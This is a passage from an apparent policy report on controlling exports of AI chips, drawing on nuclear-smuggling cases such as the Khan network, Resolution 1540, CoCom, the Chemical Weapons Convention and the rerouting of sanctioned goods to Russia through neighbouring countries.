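Supporters of chips that need a signed licence to run can argue that the requirement would destroy a diverted chip's resale value, whatever the local laws. The security objection is that whoever holds the signing key could switch off a large part of the world's AI computing. Someone who stole the key could blackmail data centres or sell licences to smugglers. In an August 2025 post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way in and turned out to have security flaws. He rejected the comparison with phones that can be locked remotely,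 because the phone's owner controls the lock.

Other governments would also object to depending on continued American permission. A Malaysian bank or hospital that ran on such chips could lose that permission during an unrelated trade dispute. A country could reasonably buy Chinese chips to avoid that risk, even if they performed somewhat worse. Splitting the key between several governments might reduce the risk, but Washington would then need their agreement to cut anyone off.

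China objected to location tracking in chips before any such mechanism existed. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia could legally sell there. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that American experts considered Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. The regulator did not distinguish between reporting a chip's location and switching it off, so even a modest location check may reduce Nvidia's legal sales in China.

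Remote disabling is also far from ready. Ansari says on-chip metering, which the allowance design depends on, still needs research. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. Together, these come to five and a half to eight years. Chips sold before then, including those already in China, would keep working without a licence.

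## What arms control has done about countries outside the rules

Nuclear smugglers were using countries without laws to stop them twenty years before the chip cases. The closest precedent is the network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had helped to build Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. The network sold Libya and Iran equipment for enriching uranium, a step towards a nuclear bomb, and some of the parts came from a Malaysian factory whose exports broke no Malaysian law. The UN Security Council responded by requiring every state to control such trade. Other agreements on strategic goods and chemicals, some older and some newer, have tried different ways of dealing with countries that hadn't joined, including trade bans and rewards for cooperating.

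### Centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory

On 4 October 2003, authorities in the Italian port of Taranto searched a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and found five containers of parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The parts were bound from Dubai to Libya, in boxes with the logo of Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff. Five weeks later, American and British intelligence officers asked the Malaysian police for help.

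According to the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), the order came from B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who knew Khan. It was worth about RM13 million, and SCOPE's staff believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Tahir sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to advise the factory. Tinner set up the machines and recommended buying 300 tonnes of aluminium from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore. Staff told the police that Tinner took back the drawings each time they finished a component and erased the copies on the factory's computers.

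SCOPE sent 14 kinds of component to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003, and Tahir sent parts on to Libya. The police list about 25,400 parts of nine kinds in the seized containers. They count exactly 2,208 parts for each of three kinds, so the cargo was probably enough for about 2,200 machines.

Every step looked like ordinary business. The aluminium was not a controlled item, and the papers named a customer in Dubai. The police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, who could not confirm that they were for centrifuges because many other industries could use them.

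The police statement calls for some caution. Much of it repeats what Tahir told the police, and the prime minister's son had a stake in SCOPE's parent company, according to the Taipei Times (2008). The police stressed that SCOPE had not made the rotors, the spinning parts that matter most. But Lieggi, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, wrote in 2010 that another company in Malaysia had supplied aluminium rotors for 200 simpler centrifuges.

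The Khan network may not have chosen Malaysia mainly for its weak laws. Salisbury (2018), in *Exploring the use of ‘third countries’ in proliferation networks*, compares the Khan case with Iranian and North Korean purchasing through Malaysia and argues that a country's level of development and the smugglers' personal connections often matter as much as lax rules. Tahir was a permanent resident of Malaysia, and the country had factories capable of precision work.

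### Prosecuting the Khan network

The Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover the seized parts, and the country had not signed the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider powers, including over some nuclear equipment.

The police also claimed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not cover centrifuge parts. This claim was weaker, because the treaty forbids members to supply equipment "especially designed or prepared" for enrichment to states without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can monitor the resulting material. But that duty binds governments, and Malaysia had not made such supply a crime.

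Malaysia never charged Tahir. Instead, it held him from May 2004 under the Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial. It released him in June 2008 and kept him under police watch, the Taipei Times reports, without saying whether investigators thought him innocent. A government with no offence to charge may still lock somebody up, but detention is a poor substitute for a trial, both for the suspect and for anyone who wants the facts tested.

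Dutch officials faced the same gap in the 1970s. According to *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), two Dutch companies supplied Pakistan with 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes. Officials asked the companies not to deliver the tubes but had no export ban to invoke, and the order was too large for the companies to give up. TIME (2011) reported that British prosecutors could not charge the engineer Peter Griffin because customs had approved his equipment sales. Griffin denies knowing that the equipment was for enrichment.

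Countries with suitable laws also struggled. Germany wanted to try Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer living in Switzerland, for treason. The Swiss agreed to extradite him only if Germany dropped that charge, according to TIME. Malaysia refused to let Tahir testify in Germany. It sent a written statement, but the court could not admit it because the defence had a right to question him. American and British intelligence agencies were reluctant to share what they knew. Lerch received five and a half years in prison and served about two.

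In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of material seized in the criminal case against Urs Tinner, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich. All three had also worked for the CIA, which agreed in June 2003 to pay them a million dollars. Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* describes how the United States pressed Switzerland to treat them leniently. Some of the seized material is permanently lost, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011). Prosecutors rebuilt the case from surviving copies and sent requests for help to 18 countries.

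The Tinners pleaded guilty in September 2012 to helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme. The court gave Friedrich a two-year suspended sentence, Urs 50 months and Marco 41 months, according to DW's *Swiss court ends nuclear puzzle* (2012). Urs and Marco had already spent that long in custody, so none of the three went back to prison. The court's president criticised the lack of legal assistance from the United States. Singapore makes a similar complaint about its requests for Supermicro's records.

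Breivik and Toft counted about fifteen people charged in eight countries by early 2007. Albright and Rietz put the number of key people in Khan's network at more than 50. Pakistan pardoned Khan, kept him under house arrest for several years, and prosecuted none of the roughly twenty people it questioned. The seizure and the publicity did more than the courts to end the network.

### Resolution 1540

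The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, two months after the Malaysian police statement. It requires states to make it a crime for non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to help others do so. Paragraph 3 requires "appropriate effective" controls on export, transit, transhipment and re-export. States must also control the financing and transport of such trade, check end users and punish violations.

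The resolution's opening paragraphs refer to non-state groups, but Chatham House, a British policy institute, points out that the duty to set up domestic controls applies to all trade in these weapons and related materials, including trade with states. The duty would therefore have covered SCOPE's shipments, even though the customer was the Libyan government.

The Council's decisions bind every UN member, so no country could stay out, as it could by refusing to sign a treaty or join a group of suppliers. But the Council did not write a common list of goods. A footnote defines "related materials" as goods that could be used to design, make or use the weapons and that are either covered by international agreements or on a national control list. A government could perhaps treat AI chips as related materials, but only after putting them on its own list, which Malaysia has not done.

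A committee of the Council's members checks compliance with help from a group of experts. Each state reports on its laws, and the experts use the report and other official information to fill in a matrix, a table that shows which required measures the country has. The committee offers advice and training but does not inspect ports or factories, and the resolution sets no penalty for a state that falls short.

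By March 2026, 185 states had sent a first report under Resolution 1540, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Eight had not, almost 22 years after the resolution asked for reports within six months. The 1540 Committee had written to all eight in June 2024, but none had reported since. The report also counts 157 states that had named an official as a point of contact.

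These figures show which governments have reported, but not whether their controls work. In its 2004 report, according to Lieggi, Malaysia described export laws "based on economic reasons", admitted that it had no comprehensive system for goods related to these weapons, and said it needed no help. Malaysia has counted as a reporting state ever since, including the six years when it had no law setting up such a system.

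The matrices are more informative, but they list laws without showing whether anyone enforces them. The committee is now updating them for a full review due by December 2027 and asked states for new information by the end of May 2026, according to the *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office. Only six of the nine posts for experts doing this work were filled in March. Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wants to give them more freedom.

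### Malaysia's six years without a law

Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, six years after the resolution. The law took effect on 1 January 2011 according to MITI's *Regulatory Updates* (2025), but *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*, from the Malaysian business association MASSA, dates enforcement from 1 April. It was only the second export control law in Southeast Asia.

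Meanwhile, smuggling through Malaysia had grown. Dubai tightened its controls on transhipment under pressure from the United States and others. This helped in Dubai, but it led buyers, particularly Iranians, to move some of their business to Malaysian ports. Lieggi counted at least six American cases since August 2008 that involved moving US military technology and equipment through Malaysia. In many cases, the buyer had given the American supplier a false end user.

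The timing suggests that the resolution was not enough to produce a law, since Malaysia had the same legal duty in 2005 as in 2010. Circumstances changed in 2009. The American ambassador publicly urged Malaysia to move faster that February, and Najib Razak, who wanted better relations with Washington, became prime minister the same year. American officials and experts helped draft the law. Parliament passed it days before Najib attended President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit, and Lieggi describes it as one of the "house gifts" that governments brought.

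This evidence is circumstantial. Germany had already listed Malaysia as a partner for legal drafting help in 2008, and a complicated law takes time to draft, so officials had probably begun work before the change of leader. The resolution also set the standard the drafters aimed to meet. The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* opens by referring to Malaysia's "international obligations", which made it easier to present the law as something other than a favour to Washington.

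Once in force, the Act produced a working permit office. An undated MITI presentation counts 22,350 permit applications approved since 2011 and 603 registered companies. These figures mostly leave out smuggling, because smugglers usually don't apply for permits. The presentation also lists problems, including too few laboratories to test goods, the high cost of holding and moving seized cargo, and coordination between several agencies.

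In 2010 diplomats in Malaysia told Lieggi that officials would hesitate to stop valuable high-tech exports without clear proof of a weapons purpose. The need to show a weapons purpose now weakens the July 2025 directive on AI chips, but Malaysia would have had no power to issue the directive without the 2010 Act.

### CoCom and its import certificates

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in 1950 without a treaty. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial technology, and each could veto another's request to sell a listed item to a forbidden country. Computers were among the most disputed items. CoCom resembles the chip controls more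 closely than any weapons agreement does, because it withheld useful commercial machines from named rivals.

Neutral countries such as Switzerland, Sweden and Austria were outside CoCom, so a smuggler could buy a machine for delivery there and send it on to the Eastern bloc. Members dealt with this partly through import certificates. A Swiss company that wanted to buy a controlled machine tool from Britain first applied to the Swiss government for a certificate, promising to bring the machine into Switzerland and not to send it on without Swiss permission. The British authorities asked for the certificate before they licensed the sale. After the machine arrived, Swiss customs could confirm its arrival on a second document, a delivery verification.

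Buyers made the promise to their own government, and breaking it could be an offence under that country's law. Swiss prosecutors could therefore act on a broken promise without having to enforce British or American law.

Countries outside CoCom that did not cooperate risked slower licences or none, and the United States could also hold back technology that their industries needed. In 1951 Switzerland quietly agreed to limit its strategic exports to the Soviet bloc. In the 1980s American law added an incentive, since countries that adopted controls comparable to CoCom's could receive the easier licensing that members had. Austria and Sweden tightened their rules on re-exporting Western technology in the mid-1980s, and by the early 1990s the United States counted both as cooperating countries, along with Finland and Switzerland.

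The evidence linking pressure to change is fairly direct here, because governments negotiated over controls and licences together, but it does not show how much less technology reached Moscow. In late 1983 West German and Swedish customs officers seized an American VAX computer system that smugglers were sending to the Soviet Union through South Africa. The seizures show that the authorities were willing to act, but also that smugglers still thought the route was worth trying. Technology also leaked from member countries. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg used false export papers to supply the Soviet Union with equipment for milling submarine propellers.

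CoCom's reward also suited the conditions of its time. Western companies led in most of the technology concerned, and losing American components would have hurt Austria or Sweden far more than turning away Soviet customers. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### Trade with non-members under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons for its members and sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and others with few peaceful uses, and members may not supply them to non-members. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and members had three years to stop trading them with non-members, except in products that contain only small amounts. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, are used in large quantities by industry. A member may sell them to a non-member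 only if that country's government certifies who will use them and for what, and promises that nobody will send them on.

A non-member therefore loses access to some supplies and has to vouch for how it uses others. Unlike the American chip controls, these rules apply equally to all non-members, and any state can escape them by joining and accepting the same duties as other members.

Membership grew from 87 states when the treaty took effect to 193 today. It is hard to tell how much the trade rules contributed, because many late joiners had little chemical industry, and diplomats and the treaty's organisation worked for years to bring them in. The countries still outside in late 2026 are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. For the first three, at least, military reasons have outweighed whatever they lose in trade. Syria joined in 2013 because of a sarin attack near Damascus and an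 American threat to bomb the country, not because of the trade rules.

The clearest evidence that the Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on trade with non-members mattered comes from the United States. In early 1997 the Senate had still not approved the treaty, although American diplomats had helped to write it. The American chemical industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost companies as much as $600 million a year in exports, though opponents disputed the figure. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April, five days before it took effect. Trade was only one of the arguments for approval, but it gave a powerful industry a reason to lobby for the treaty.

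The rule can harm places that are willing to comply but cannot join. Taiwan, for example, has a large chemical industry but cannot join the treaty, because it has no seat at the United Nations and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It has said that it will follow the treaty anyway, but members still have to treat it as a non-member.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its 42 members include Russia but not China. Each member decides for itself whether to grant an export licence, whereas CoCom members could veto one another's. Members agree on control lists and exchange some information about sales. The arrangement has no rule against trading with outsiders, so countries lose nothing directly by staying out.

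Many countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement copy its control lists. The arrangement is probably only part of the reason, since UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required states to have export controls and a ready-made list saved them work. India went further, bringing its control list into line with Wassenaar's and joining in December 2017. The next year, the United States made India eligible for easier licensing of many sensitive goods. This looks much like the old CoCom bargain of easier licensing in return for adopting controls, but the reward came from the United States rather than from Wassenaar.

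The need for consensus, which kept the American chip controls off the lists, became a bigger obstacle after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That year the European Union, the United States and ten like-minded states restricted exports to Russia through their own laws, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

In September 2024 BIS did something similar for some chipmaking equipment and quantum computers. It required licences to export them to almost every country, then exempted exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This lets governments that already agree move quickly, but it does little to persuade a transit country that mainly sells services and has no chipmaking equipment of its own to protect to adopt such controls.

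### Testing the comparison with chips

Chips differ from the goods in these earlier agreements in ways that help and hinder control.

| | Centrifuge parts | Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make them | Many precision workshops | Chemical companies in many countries | A handful of designers and factories |
| Lawful uses | Similar parts serve oil, gas and water treatment | Plastics, flame retardants and other products | Research, medicine, advertising, chatbots |
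| Use that governments agree to forbid | Nuclear weapons for terrorists or, under the 1968 treaty, for most states | Chemical weapons | None so far |
| After the sale | The parts go into a machine | The customer uses the chemical up | The chip works for years, and its owner can resell it |

The biggest advantage chip controls have over earlier arms control is the small number of makers. Tahir first planned to make the centrifuge parts in Turkey, then turned to a Malaysian factory with 30 staff, which needed only aluminium, ordinary machine tools and a consultant. Nobody can replace Nvidia and TSMC this way. If a few governments and companies stop supplying a buyer, the buyer has to find someone willing to resell existing chips. This gives exporting countries more power over countries outside the rules than the Chemical Weapons Convention ever had, without needing 193 members.

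The lack of agreement about what counts as wrongdoing matters most for any attempt to copy Resolution 1540. The Security Council could require every state to pass criminal laws because no government openly defended giving nuclear weapons to terrorists. With chips, the forbidden act is often a sale to an ordinary Chinese company for a purpose that is legal in the United States and everywhere else. Even if the Council could agree on a resolution, governments would first have to decide which acts to punish.

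Owning chips is also legal, so police learn much less from finding a server in a warehouse than from finding a drum of nerve agent. Enforcement has to rely on permits and records. SCOPE's entire order was worth about as much as 18 of the servers that Malaysian customs seized in June 2026. The chip trade is so much larger that an office like Malaysia's would have to check a far greater number of valuable shipments, nearly all of them lawful.

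CoCom's import certificate fits this situation better than a ban. Singapore probably cannot prosecute the buyer in the earlier example, which honestly buys servers for its own use and sells them to China a year later. If the buyer had promised the Singaporean government not to re-export the servers without permission, the sale could be an offence under Singaporean law. Singapore could then search the company's offices and perhaps extradite its director. The certificate would also give Malaysia the importers' names that it asked Washington for in December 2026.

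A certificate proves only that someone made a promise, and a delivery verification proves only that the goods arrived. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, a customs officer could truthfully have stamped the verification form, because prosecutors say the servers reached the buyer before going on to China. Chips keep their value long after the first delivery, so they would also need later checks, through location signals or repeated visits.

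The system would not cover remote access either. There is a small precedent for controlling use as well as delivery. In the late 1980s the United States let India buy a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, on conditions that restricted who could use it and for what. Governments could supervise one famous machine this way, but it would be much harder to supervise thousands of servers in Johor that customers rent by the hour.

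Transit countries would also want something in return. In January 2025 the White House said that governments could double their quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule by aligning their export controls with Washington's. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many would have accepted. The American rule of November 2026 is harsher. Its exemption depends on whether the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, so a Malaysian law that copied the American thresholds would not by itself free Malaysian companies from needing a licence. Austria and Sweden got easier access to American technology for changing their rules, while Malaysia has been offered relief from possible punishment. Up to half of Malaysia's data-centre industry depends on the customers it would have to refuse.

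A chip treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would also have trouble including Taiwan. If members agreed to sell chips only to one another, Taiwan would have to be a member, because its factories make most of the world's advanced chips. But the convention is open only to recognised states, which leaves Taiwan out, and China would object to any wording in a new treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. An informal group like CoCom or the Wassenaar Arrangement, neither of which was based on a treaty, could include Taiwan more easily, but it could not bind countries outside the group.

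## What sanctions enforcement has done about transit countries

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and several other governments banned exports of many goods to Russia, from semiconductors to luxury clothes. They coordinated these sanctions without a treaty, as CoCom's members had done, and most countries did not join. Western goods were soon reaching Russia through countries with no law against sending them. Customs statistics show this trade much more clearly than the AI chip trade, so economists have measured its growth and, to some extent, what happened when governments tried to stop it.

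### Why transit countries could keep trading with Russia

Like the chip controls, the sanctions are not backed by a UN Security Council decision, because Russia can veto one. Turkey is a NATO member and an EU candidate, but neither status obliges it to adopt EU sanctions. Its government opposes them, though it has repeatedly promised to prevent anyone from evading them on Turkish soil, according to Daily Sabah. The United Arab Emirates did not join the sanctions either. In October 2022, after a sanctioned Russian's yacht had anchored in Hong Kong, the city's leader, John Lee, said the city had no legal basis for acting on other governments' unilateral sanctions.

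Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union with Russia and Belarus that has no routine customs checks at its internal borders. Once a German machine tool has cleared customs in Kyrgyzstan, a truck can take it to Moscow without another routine check. To enforce Western sanctions, these governments would have had to set up controls on goods going to Russia, the union's largest member.

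According to *A game of cat and mouse*, a report from the Polish research institute OSW, governments that had not joined the sanctions did not openly endorse evasion, but they typically acted against it only under pressure from the countries that had imposed sanctions.

### Measuring the detour

*The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023), an early study for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), showed that EU exports to Russia fell sharply after March 2022 while EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose. According to the bank's summary, exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries grew by an extra 30 per cent compared with exports of other goods.

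The comparison with other goods matters because trade with these countries could have grown for innocent reasons, such as a stronger economy. Suppose EU exports of sanctioned goods to Kazakhstan rise by 70 per cent and exports of other goods there by 40 per cent. The stronger economy may explain the 40 per cent, which leaves 30 percentage points. But perhaps the world is buying more of these particular goods. If exports to the rest of the world rise by 15 per cent for sanctioned goods and 10 per cent for others, that accounts for another 5 points:

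(70 − 40) − (15 − 10) = 25

Economists call this a triple difference because it compares two periods, two groups of goods and two groups of countries. The remaining 25 points are the suspicious part.

*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024), a longer version of the EBRD study, applies this method to monthly trade up to December 2023. EU and British exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by 25 to 45 per cent more than exports of other goods. Those countries' exports of sanctioned goods to Russia more than tripled relative to other goods. The new routes took only two to four months to set up.

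Many of the goods never reached the country named on the export papers. Trucks from Europe to Kazakhstan often cross Russia, and a trader can unload the goods there. Chupilkin and colleagues looked for these shipments by comparing EU export records with the three neighbours' import records, as Fisman and Wei had done for Hong Kong and China. The two sets of records matched closely until 2021. In each of the next two years, more than $2 billion of goods appeared in the EU's records but not in the neighbours'. For one class of vehicle parts, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan had recorded between 89 and 110 per cent of the exports that the EU and Britain reported, but in 2022 they recorded 30 per cent.

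Goods lost in transit made up about half of the abnormal exports to the three countries. The gap was far smaller for other neutral neighbours, probably because border officers there record whether goods have left Russia or the customs union. EU trade with India, which has no land border with the union, did not change significantly.

All this replaced less than 10 per cent of the direct exports that Russia lost. But for more than 450 types of product, exports to the three neighbours rose by at least half as much as direct exports to Russia fell, and for laptops the rise was larger than the fall. The business was also valuable to the transit countries. In Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, the extra imports from Western economies alone were worth 8 to 11 per cent of GDP in 2022.

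### Separating evasion from a change of supplier

When the EU stops selling to Russia, European companies look for other customers and Russian companies look for other suppliers. EU exports to countries in between, and those countries' exports to Russia, can therefore both grow even if nobody forwards any European products. Economists call this "trade diversion", but export control officials use "diversion" to mean illegally rerouting goods.

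*Dodging Trade Sanctions?* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, 2025) compares Russia-friendly countries, including Turkey, China and Kazakhstan, with neutral ones across 44 types of product with military uses. Both groups could legally sell to Russia, so if Russia had only replaced Western goods with theirs, both should have sold more. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the friendly countries' chance of selling it a given product rose by about 20 percentage points more than the neutral countries' did. Western countries also became 4 percentage points more likely to sell such products to the friendly countries.

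The friendly countries include China, which makes many of these products itself, so some of the increase may still be Chinese goods replacing European ones. Scheckenhofer and colleagues therefore also looked at recorded re-exports, which are goods that a country imports and sends on with little processing. The chance of re-exports to Russia rose by about 8 percentage points more in friendly countries than in neutral ones, but only three small friendly countries, Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan, publish the figures.

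*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026), a newer study with data up to 2024, finds less rerouting. Ito estimates that the embargo cut direct EU exports of the covered goods to Russia by 73 per cent, and by 93 per cent for the goods most useful to the military. Countries that imported more of a product from the EU also exported more of it to Russia, but a 1 per cent increase in imports went with only a 0.02 to 0.03 per cent increase in exports. Ito concludes that Russia mostly switched to other suppliers.

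Ito's method probably misses much of the evasion because it leaves out Kyrgyzstan and Armenia and uses the transit countries' import records, which do not include goods that disappeared in Russia on the way there. But both studies found that Chinese, Turkish and other suppliers did more than smugglers to replace European exports.

### Higher prices and substitute goods

Using Russian customs data, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues found in *Trade Sanctions* (2025) that imports of the products that particular countries had banned fell by 55 per cent, though many substitutes were available. Emlinger and Lefebvre found in *Working Around Sanctions* (2025) that countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced the lost supply for a third of sanctioned products and two thirds of strategic ones.

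Russian import prices rose by 15.7 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2022, according to Emlinger and Lefebvre's index. Russia's new suppliers were cheaper on average, so the increase presumably came from existing suppliers raising their prices. *From sanctions to price surges*, a Bank of Finland study by Korhonen and Simola, also found that prices of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when the goods came from countries that had not imposed sanctions.

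The table gives the changes in average price per unit that Chupilkin and colleagues estimated for 2022 and 2023, compared with what earlier trends and trade with other countries would suggest.

| Trade | Change in price per unit |
|---|---|
| EU to Russia | Up 11 per cent |
| EU to the three neighbours | Up 3 per cent |
| The three neighbours to Russia | Up about 70 per cent |
| Turkey to Russia | Up about 20 per cent |
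| China to Russia | No clear change overall, but dual-use and industrial goods rose 10 to 15 per cent more than others |

The 70 per cent probably includes the middlemen's profit, but some of it may reflect a shift to more expensive models, because a customs code for computers covers both cheap and expensive ones.

Some replacements came from Western companies' own foreign factories. *Too late, too narrow* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports a Kyiv School of Economics finding that subsidiaries of Western companies originally produced 44 per cent of the goods Russia bought from non-sanctioning countries. The article describes a November 2026 audit of EU trade sanctions by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's financial watchdog. The auditors treat production of banned goods by an EU company's foreign subsidiary as a form of circumvention.

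### The shared list of priority goods

In 2023 the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on a common list of the goods Russia's military needed most, based largely on parts that investigators had found in Russian weapons. The list now covers 50 customs codes, including those for integrated circuits, navigation equipment and ball bearings. International trade statistics use more than 5,000 codes, so the list lets customs officers, banks and diplomats in transit countries focus on about 1 per cent of them.

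The evidence that this helped is mixed. In Scheckenhofer and colleagues' data, friendly countries' extra chance of selling these goods to Russia fell from 21.9 percentage points in 2022 to 17.8 in 2023, but each figure has a standard error of more than 5 points, so the fall could be random. For recorded re-exports from Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan, the fall was much clearer, from 13.5 points to 1.7. Yet Western countries' extra chance of selling to the friendly countries rose from 3.7 to 5.2 points. If the priority list had stopped goods from reaching Russia through these countries, that figure should have fallen too.

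Somewhat better evidence supports the EU's February 2023 ban on carrying dual-use goods across Russia. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the missing trade in these goods afterwards declined somewhat relative to other goods. The ban also makes trade harder for honest importers in landlocked countries, because few overland routes from Europe to Central Asia avoid both Russia and Iran.

Neither measure ended the trade. Shipments of some priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*. The Brussels Times reports that EU-made parts still turn up in recently built Russian missiles and drones. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) finds that the EU is largely effective at stopping direct exports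 of the goods Russia's military needs most, but that circumvention remains an issue.

### Threatening foreign banks

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which authorised the US Treasury to impose secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Banks around the world keep accounts at American banks to make dollar payments, and the Treasury can cut off those accounts. A Turkish bank that processes a payment for machine tools bound for Russia may break no Turkish law, but it could lose its dollar business. The Treasury can act against a bank that dealt with such customers "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024).

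Turkish exports to Russia fell soon afterwards, to $2.1 billion in the first three months of 2024, a third less than a year earlier, according to the Financial Times' *Turkey’s trade with Russia drops after US pressure* (2024). Banks seem to have become cautious about lawful business as well, since Daily Sabah reported delays to payments for Russian oil, which the order did not target. The order probably caused much of the fall in exports, though comparing two quarters cannot rule out other causes, such as weaker Russian demand.

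Traders partly adapted by turning to small regional Chinese banks, which have less to lose from US secondary sanctions if they do little dollar business. China's larger banks stopped accepting yuan payments from Russian companies in April 2024. From May, more Russian companies made arrangements with smaller banks, and trade began to recover in the second half of the year, according to GIS's *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership*.

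Chupilkin and colleagues had already found signs that banks' checks on their customers limit rerouting. Rerouting through the three neighbours was much smaller for the kinds of goods that traders usually finance with letters of credit. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the seller once the goods ship, and both the buyer's and the seller's banks check their customers before they take part.

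The US government hesitated to use the power against the largest offenders. Edward Fishman, a former Treasury official, said many companies had defied the threats, but asked, "do you really want to strain your relationship with the UAE or China?" (Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia?*). Sanctions on a major Chinese bank could also stop American companies from paying their suppliers.

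### Contract clauses and a ban on a whole country

Since March 2024, the EU has required its exporters to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts when they sell priority goods and certain other sensitive items to buyers outside the EU. The contract must also give the exporter an adequate remedy for a breach, such as a penalty payment, and the exporter must tell its own government about any breach it discovers. Buyers in close partner countries, such as the United States and Japan, are exempt.

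The clause lets the exporter sue a Kazakh buyer who has broken no Kazakh law, but it gives Kazakh police nothing to investigate. It binds only the buyer who signs it, so a dealer who buys the goods from that buyer may have made no such promise. Nobody appears to have measured the clause's effect. It came into force less than three months after the American order on banks, so the effects of the two might be hard to separate even in a careful study.

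The EU also puts individual foreign companies on sanctions or export control lists. In July 2026 it listed two companies from Kazakhstan, three from Kyrgyzstan, and a Kyrgyz bank (Ismailov, 2026, *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*). That October it announced sanctions on nine more entities and three people (Council of the EU, 2026, *Closing loopholes*). Two of the nine are trading firms in Turkey that the EU accuses of taking part in circumvention schemes, according to The Brussels Times. As with the American Entity List, a trader can get around these lists by registering another company.

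In June 2023 the EU gave itself the power to stop exports of selected goods to an entire country. It first used the power on 23 April 2026, when it banned exports of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan. Kyrgyz imports of controlled EU goods had risen about 800 per cent from pre-war levels, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU's 20th Russia Sanctions Package*. Exporters must now consider the risk in the destination country as well as the buyer, according to Ropes & Gray's *The EU's 20th Sanctions Package Against Russia*. Kyrgyzstan's president, Sadyr Japarov, had already objected to Western sanctions on Kyrgyz banks, and in August 2025 he asked the American and British leaders not to politicise the economy.

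The delay had more to do with politics than with the evidence. EU sanctions need the agreement of every member, and Hungary's government blocked the package until it lost an election in mid-April, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU imposes “anti-circumvention” sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia*. The EU had also tried diplomacy, but the auditors noted that its sanctions envoy could offer no financial incentive to the governments he visited.

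No published figures yet show whether the ban has reduced shipments to Russia. Traders can still send the same machines to Kazakhstan, which is in a customs union with Kyrgyzstan and Russia, and honest Kyrgyz workshops lose their European supplier. Kyrgyzstan is also a small market, so the EU risked little trade by offending it. Experts at a briefing that year wondered whether the EU could do the same to China, according to the UK Defence Journal's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan but China question remains unanswered*. The EU sells China about €200 billion of goods a year.

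### How the Financial Action Task Force gets laws passed

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty and cannot issue fines, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its 40 recommendations. These require governments to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, make banks check their customers, and apply the UN's financial sanctions related to weapons of mass destruction.

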